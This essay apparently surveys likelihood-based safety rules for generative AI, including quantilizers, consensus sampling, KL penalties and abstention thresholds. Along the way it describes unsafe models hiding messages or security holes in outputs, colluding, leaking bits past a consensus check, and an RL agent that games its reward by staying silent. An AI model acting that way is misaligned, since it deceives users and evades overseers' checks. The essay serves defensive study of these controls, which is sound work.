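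## Safety rules that reject what other models find improbable

Some harmful outputs are even harder to check than an untested hypothesis. A picture can contain a secret message that nobody can detect without the key, and a long program can contain a deliberate security hole. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that no person or AI system, however capable, can reliably find or remove such messages or security holes just by inspecting the output.

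A model that hides a message in a picture has to choose from the few pictures that encode it, so it gives its chosen picture a much higher probability than an honest model would. This difference is a clue that the picture may hide a message. An output that a trusted source could easily have produced is less suspect, so some safety researchers want a likelihood threshold even where they know it will reject good answers.

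### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers applies this idea to systems that choose actions by score. *New paper*, a 2015 summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the danger of always taking the highest-scoring action. If the score leaves out something people care about, that action may be terrible. For example, a system told to reduce cancer rates might do so by making another fatal disease more common.

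A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks an action from that fraction at random. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small example of a faulty score, which is partly based on something irrelevant:

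| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A system that maximises the score always picks C, the worst output. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 samples from the top half of the distribution, which consists of all of C and nearly all of A, so it picks A 96% of the time and C 4%. With q = 0.02, it always picks C.

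A quantilizer that keeps only a fraction q of the base distribution makes any action at most 1/q times as likely. The expected harm from its choice is therefore at most 1/q times that of a random choice from the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. It holds for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to define.

The same limit applies to good answers. If the best answer to a question has a base probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will return it at most once in 10,000 attempts on average, even if the score correctly ranks it first. In the table, C would appear only 4% of the time even if it were the best output. MIRI accepts that avoiding unconventional strategies reduces the benefits of a very capable system as well as the risks.

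The guarantee also depends on how good the base distribution is. Best-of-N sampling, a common way to use a score with language models, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. This multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N, so the best of 100 has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested best-of-N sampling with a small Llama model and a learned reward. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 draws. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A limit of 512 times the base rate gives no protection against mistakes that the base model makes in one answer out of five.

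*When to use quantilization* states that the method assumes people may forget to penalise some failures in the score, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The base distribution may also fail to represent trustworthy people. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, warn that a model trained to predict text may come to predict the output of other AI systems without anyone noticing.

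Repeated choices weaken the limit further. If a system applies a quantilizer with q = 0.1 separately to three linked decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 times more probable than under the base distribution. Applying it to each token in a reply of several hundred tokens would allow a far larger increase, so the rule has to apply to whole answers.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues do not assume that any particular source is trustworthy. Their method, consensus sampling, takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It works as follows:

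1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the result.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means returning no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the models give an answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.00001 and 0.00002, it looks like the output of one unsafe model. The two lowest probabilities average 0.000015 and all three average about 0.0067, so the rule accepts the answer with probability 0.000015/0.0067, or about 0.2%. If the probabilities are 0.02, 0.015 and 0.018, the averages are 0.0165 and about 0.0177, and the rule accepts the answer about 93% of the time.

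The risk of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In one draw, the chance of drawing a given answer is the average of the probabilities that all k models assign to it. Multiplying this by the acceptance rate gives the average of the s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the s safe models, whichever ones they are. Making up to R draws raises the chance of returning that answer by at most a factor of R. For example, if two of three models are safe and each produces a harmful answer once in a million, the system with R = 30 produces one at most 30 times in a million, even if the third model always produces harmful answers.

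Kalai and colleagues also prove that the unsafe models can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information per answer, or about five bits when R is 30, but the leaks can add up over many answers. The method should work better against a hidden trigger planted in one model than against prompts that make many models misbehave, because those prompts make the supposedly safe models fail too.

One experiment tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did, although with only 30 prompts the true rate could be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one draw and on none with four. The other two sources were the same image model, so they assigned identical probabilities to every picture, unlike independently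 developed models.

### Disagreement and rarity

Consensus sampling penalizes disagreement between models more than low probability. If all three probabilities in the second example were a million times lower, the rule would still accept the answer 93% of the time. So it can accept a reply in a minority dialect if every model assigns the reply the same low probability, although the models will seldom produce one. A fixed perplexity cutoff would reject the reply for the reasons given in the section on African American English.

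The rule mainly rejects good answers when only one model can produce them. Suppose a developer trains one of the three models on a dialect, and each token of a 20-token reply becomes twice as probable under that model as under the other two. The whole reply is then about a million times as probable under that model as under the others, and the rule accepts it about three times in a million. The rule would be no more likely to accept a proof that only one model could find.

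Kalai and colleagues admit that the method may discard "unique or seemingly superior outputs". They consider this unavoidable, because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted. In their account, it looked like the most elegant option, and people learned only years later that the National Security Agency had built in a secret way to break it.

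The argument for these rules is strong when the harm would be serious and inspection cannot reveal it. It is weaker for a mathematical proof, because a proof checker can verify the proof whatever its source. The checker would not find a message hidden in the wording, but a developer may not mind if the model has no secrets to pass on.

### Honest models that rarely agree

A more practical problem is that honest models may reject one another's answers. Kalai and colleagues measure agreement by overlap. For two models, this means taking the lower of their two probabilities for every possible answer and adding them all up. Identical models have an overlap of 1. With three models, two of them safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

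(1 − overlap/2)^R

so an overlap of 0.2 and 30 draws give at most a 4% chance.

The overlap can be far smaller for long texts. Suppose two honest models always make the same points, but one prefers "large" to "big" 70% of the time and the other has the opposite preference. The table shows the effect of many independent choices like this one, assuming the third model gives all of these answers zero probability.

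| Choices in the text | Overlap | Chance of getting an answer in 30 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.065 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.05% |

More draws would not solve the problem, because a system would need about 64,000 on average to get one answer to the longest text, and allowing that many would raise the risk limit by the same factor.

Real models may do better than this, because a good model tends to keep using "large" once the word has appeared twice. But Kalai and colleagues report that Vyas and colleagues found very little overlap in earlier experiments, even between models trained in the same way. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to suit short or tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas, and leave raising the overlap in longer texts to future work.

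### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that never abstains. It starts with the same R draws. If all of them are rejected, it returns one of those that came closest to acceptance.

In simulations, this greatly increased the share of requests that a safe model answered. The table includes the share answered by unsafe models, which can be calculated from the reported figures.

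| Situation | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The paper presents this as a large gain in safety because its "safe rate" counts an abstention as a failure. But if abstaining is harmless, the reliable version is about twice as dangerous, because it returns answers from unsafe models about twice as often. An unsafe model's answer isn't always harmful, but a user worried about hidden sabotage would probably prefer no answer.

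The proof has a similar weakness because its limit on risk includes an extra term, equal to the chance that all R draws fail multiplied by the chance that the fallback answer is harmful. This term is negligible if the models overlap enough and R is large. For the text with 100 word choices, all 30 draws fail 99.95% of the time, so the limit depends almost entirely on the fallback.

The fallback can also return an answer that consensus sampling was meant to stop. With three models and two draws, it finds the highest probability that any model gives to each rejected answer, then returns the answer for which that probability is higher. If the models give one answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.00001 and 0.00002, and the other 0.01, 0.01 and 0.009, the fallback returns the first, even though two of the models give it almost no probability. More draws make this less likely, because the suspicious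 answer must then be among the two that came closest to acceptance.

### A limit that lets bad behaviour through

A likelihood limit can reject good answers, and it can also admit behaviour that no trusted person would show. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to a reference model during reinforcement learning. The reference model only predicts what people would do, and it does so imperfectly.

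Suppose trusted people would never take a certain action, but the reference model, which has too little data from similar situations to rule it out, gives it a probability of 5%. The reference model still approximates the people well. A trained model that takes the action 5% of the time matches the reference model exactly and incurs no penalty, yet its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem gets worse in new situations. A careful predictor should not rule out behaviour it has little data on, especially if the behaviour is simple to describe, and a system that maximises reward can search for such behaviour. They prove, for an idealised predictor, that after any simple event that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while keeping a small KL divergence from the predictor. More training data helps very little,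 because simple new events keep occurring.

The penalty is small partly because the system incurs it only once. Making a behaviour certain when the reference model gives it a probability p incurs a penalty of ln(1/p), measured in units called nats. For a behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, the penalty is about ten nats. If the reference model tends to continue whatever pattern it sees, the rest of the episode then adds almost nothing to the penalty.

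To test this, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat with a student, played by a copy of the open model Mixtral. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. Another copy of Mixtral was the reference model, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then gave an empty reply, which earned a neutral score of 0.5, apparently better than the agent could expect from talking. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty messages. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour but could not fully sustain it. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the agent's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

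Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within its limit when measured against the model, but not when measured against the people whose text the model learned from. The experiment supports the part of the argument about simple, improbable behaviour, but it does not show that such behaviour would be catastrophic. The researchers say current systems are too weak to test the full theory.

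They conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average per token was lower, but the agent was silent at least as often.

### Using the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the single reference model with a set of predictors that all fit the human data reasonably well. For each action, the system uses the lowest probability that any predictor assigns it. These minimums may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

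| Action | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.10 |

If one of the predictors is correct, the lowest probability that any of them gives an action is never above the true one, so requiring a model to stay close to these minimums is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the trusted people. Here, no model with a finite KL divergence from the minimums can take action C.

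This closes the gap by making the rule stricter, so it also rejects more good answers. If even one plausible predictor has never encountered a valid action, the rule blocks it. The researchers acknowledge that the method could limit systems that would otherwise outperform people. They also don't know how to compute the rule for a real language model. A handful of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible predictors, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. The theory does imply that requests for help become rare over time.

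### What abstaining costs

If a safety rule abstains on a suspicious answer, a person can decide whether to accept it. This helps when an expert can judge the answer, as with a reply in dialect or an unfamiliar treatment plan, but not when the answer contains a hidden message that the person cannot see either. Human review also takes time. A service that receives a million requests a day and refers 1% of them to people needs 10,000 reviews a day.

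A system also needs a rule for when to abstain. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer each medical exam question eight times. When all eight answers agree, the model evidently gives that answer a high probability. Yet the unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of 746 such questions in one exam set, and on 79% of such questions in an expert-level set. No rule based on agreement can catch these errors.

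The researchers therefore checked whether the eight explanations supported one another, and whether the system changed its answer after searching for evidence against it. It changed wrong answers 14 to 26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3 to 5.5%. Using both checks, the researchers set a threshold intended to keep the error rate below 15%. The system then answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0% instead of 13.4%. For the 746 questions, that would withhold about 270 correct answers to stop about 63 wrong ones.

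That trade-off may be worthwhile in medicine. Wang and colleagues cite a trial in which incorrect suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. But the guarantee depends on new questions resembling the ones used to set the threshold, so it offers less assurance to patients who have unusual conditions or describe their conditions in unusual ways.

### Comparing answers instead of wording

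If honest models disagree mostly about wording, a system can compare what their answers mean. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve each problem separately and compared only their final answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all four agreed on 85% of problems and were right on 99.5% of those. For programming problems, Liu ran the models' programs on the same inputs and compared the outputs. Programs passed further tests 95% of the time when all the outputs matched and 53% of the time when they did not.

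Requiring unanimity rejects many correct answers on harder problems. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the most common answer among the four models was right on 21 of the 30 problems. Whenever all four agreed, they were right. Liu also tested a version that asks two models first and the other two only if those disagree. It needed an average of 3.2 answers per problem, so the first two models must have disagreed on about 18 problems. All four can therefore have agreed on at most about 12, and a rule that required unanimity would have rejected at least about nine correct answers.

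Comparing meanings also removes the protection that motivated consensus sampling, because a secret can be in the wording. Two models may both answer 42 while one model's explanation contains a hidden password. Kalai and colleagues suggest a compromise in which large models supply short hints and a small, trusted model writes the answer. The hints could still carry a little hidden information, though much less than a full page of text, and the small model may be unable to write an answer that depends on the large models' abilities.

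### More varied models

A group of models is more useful if its members make different mistakes. Liu measured the correlation between errors, where 1 means that models always fail on the same problems. It was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. The models still shared some misconceptions. On the science test GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time, partly because every model assumed the same textbook convention.

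A more varied set of models can also help the rule accept rare valid answers. In the earlier dialect example, only one of the three models gave the reply in dialect a high probability, and the rule almost never accepted it. If a second model gives the reply the same high probability, the acceptance rate rises to about 75%.

Models trained in different ways write differently, which reduces the overlap that consensus sampling needs. A developer might train all the models on the same collection of dialect writing and otherwise keep them as independent as possible, but any error or planted trigger in that collection could then affect all of them.

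### Thresholds for different stakes

Yu and colleagues object that keeping the whole distribution of answers close to the base model is too conservative, because it blocks better answers that are only slightly unusual. They instead lower each answer's score according to how uncertain they think its reward is. To estimate this, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treat a large prediction error as a sign of uncertainty. On the school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy with 512 draws from 71.5% to 81.1%.

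The method still penalises atypical answers, though a high enough reward can compensate. On the harder reasoning tasks, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward worked best, with 22.1% accuracy at 512 draws, compared with 11.0% for combining typicality and reward. This result supports using likelihood gates when the alternative is a poor reward model.

How strict a safety rule should be depends on how bad each kind of error is. If releasing a harmful answer is C times as bad as losing a good one, a system should release an answer only when its chance of being harmful is below 1/(1 + C). For C = 10 that is about 9%, and for C = 1,000 it is about 0.1%. Developers cannot determine this chance from a language model's probability for the answer alone, because it also depends on how often improbable answers are harmful.

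Kalai and colleagues include a slack parameter L in consensus sampling that multiplies the acceptance rate by 2^L, up to a maximum of 100%, and raises the limit on risk by the same factor. With L = 5, the rule would accept the suspicious answer from the first example about 7% of the time instead of 0.2%. A developer might choose L = 5 for a model that writes poems and has no access to private data, but keep L at zero for one that writes security software.
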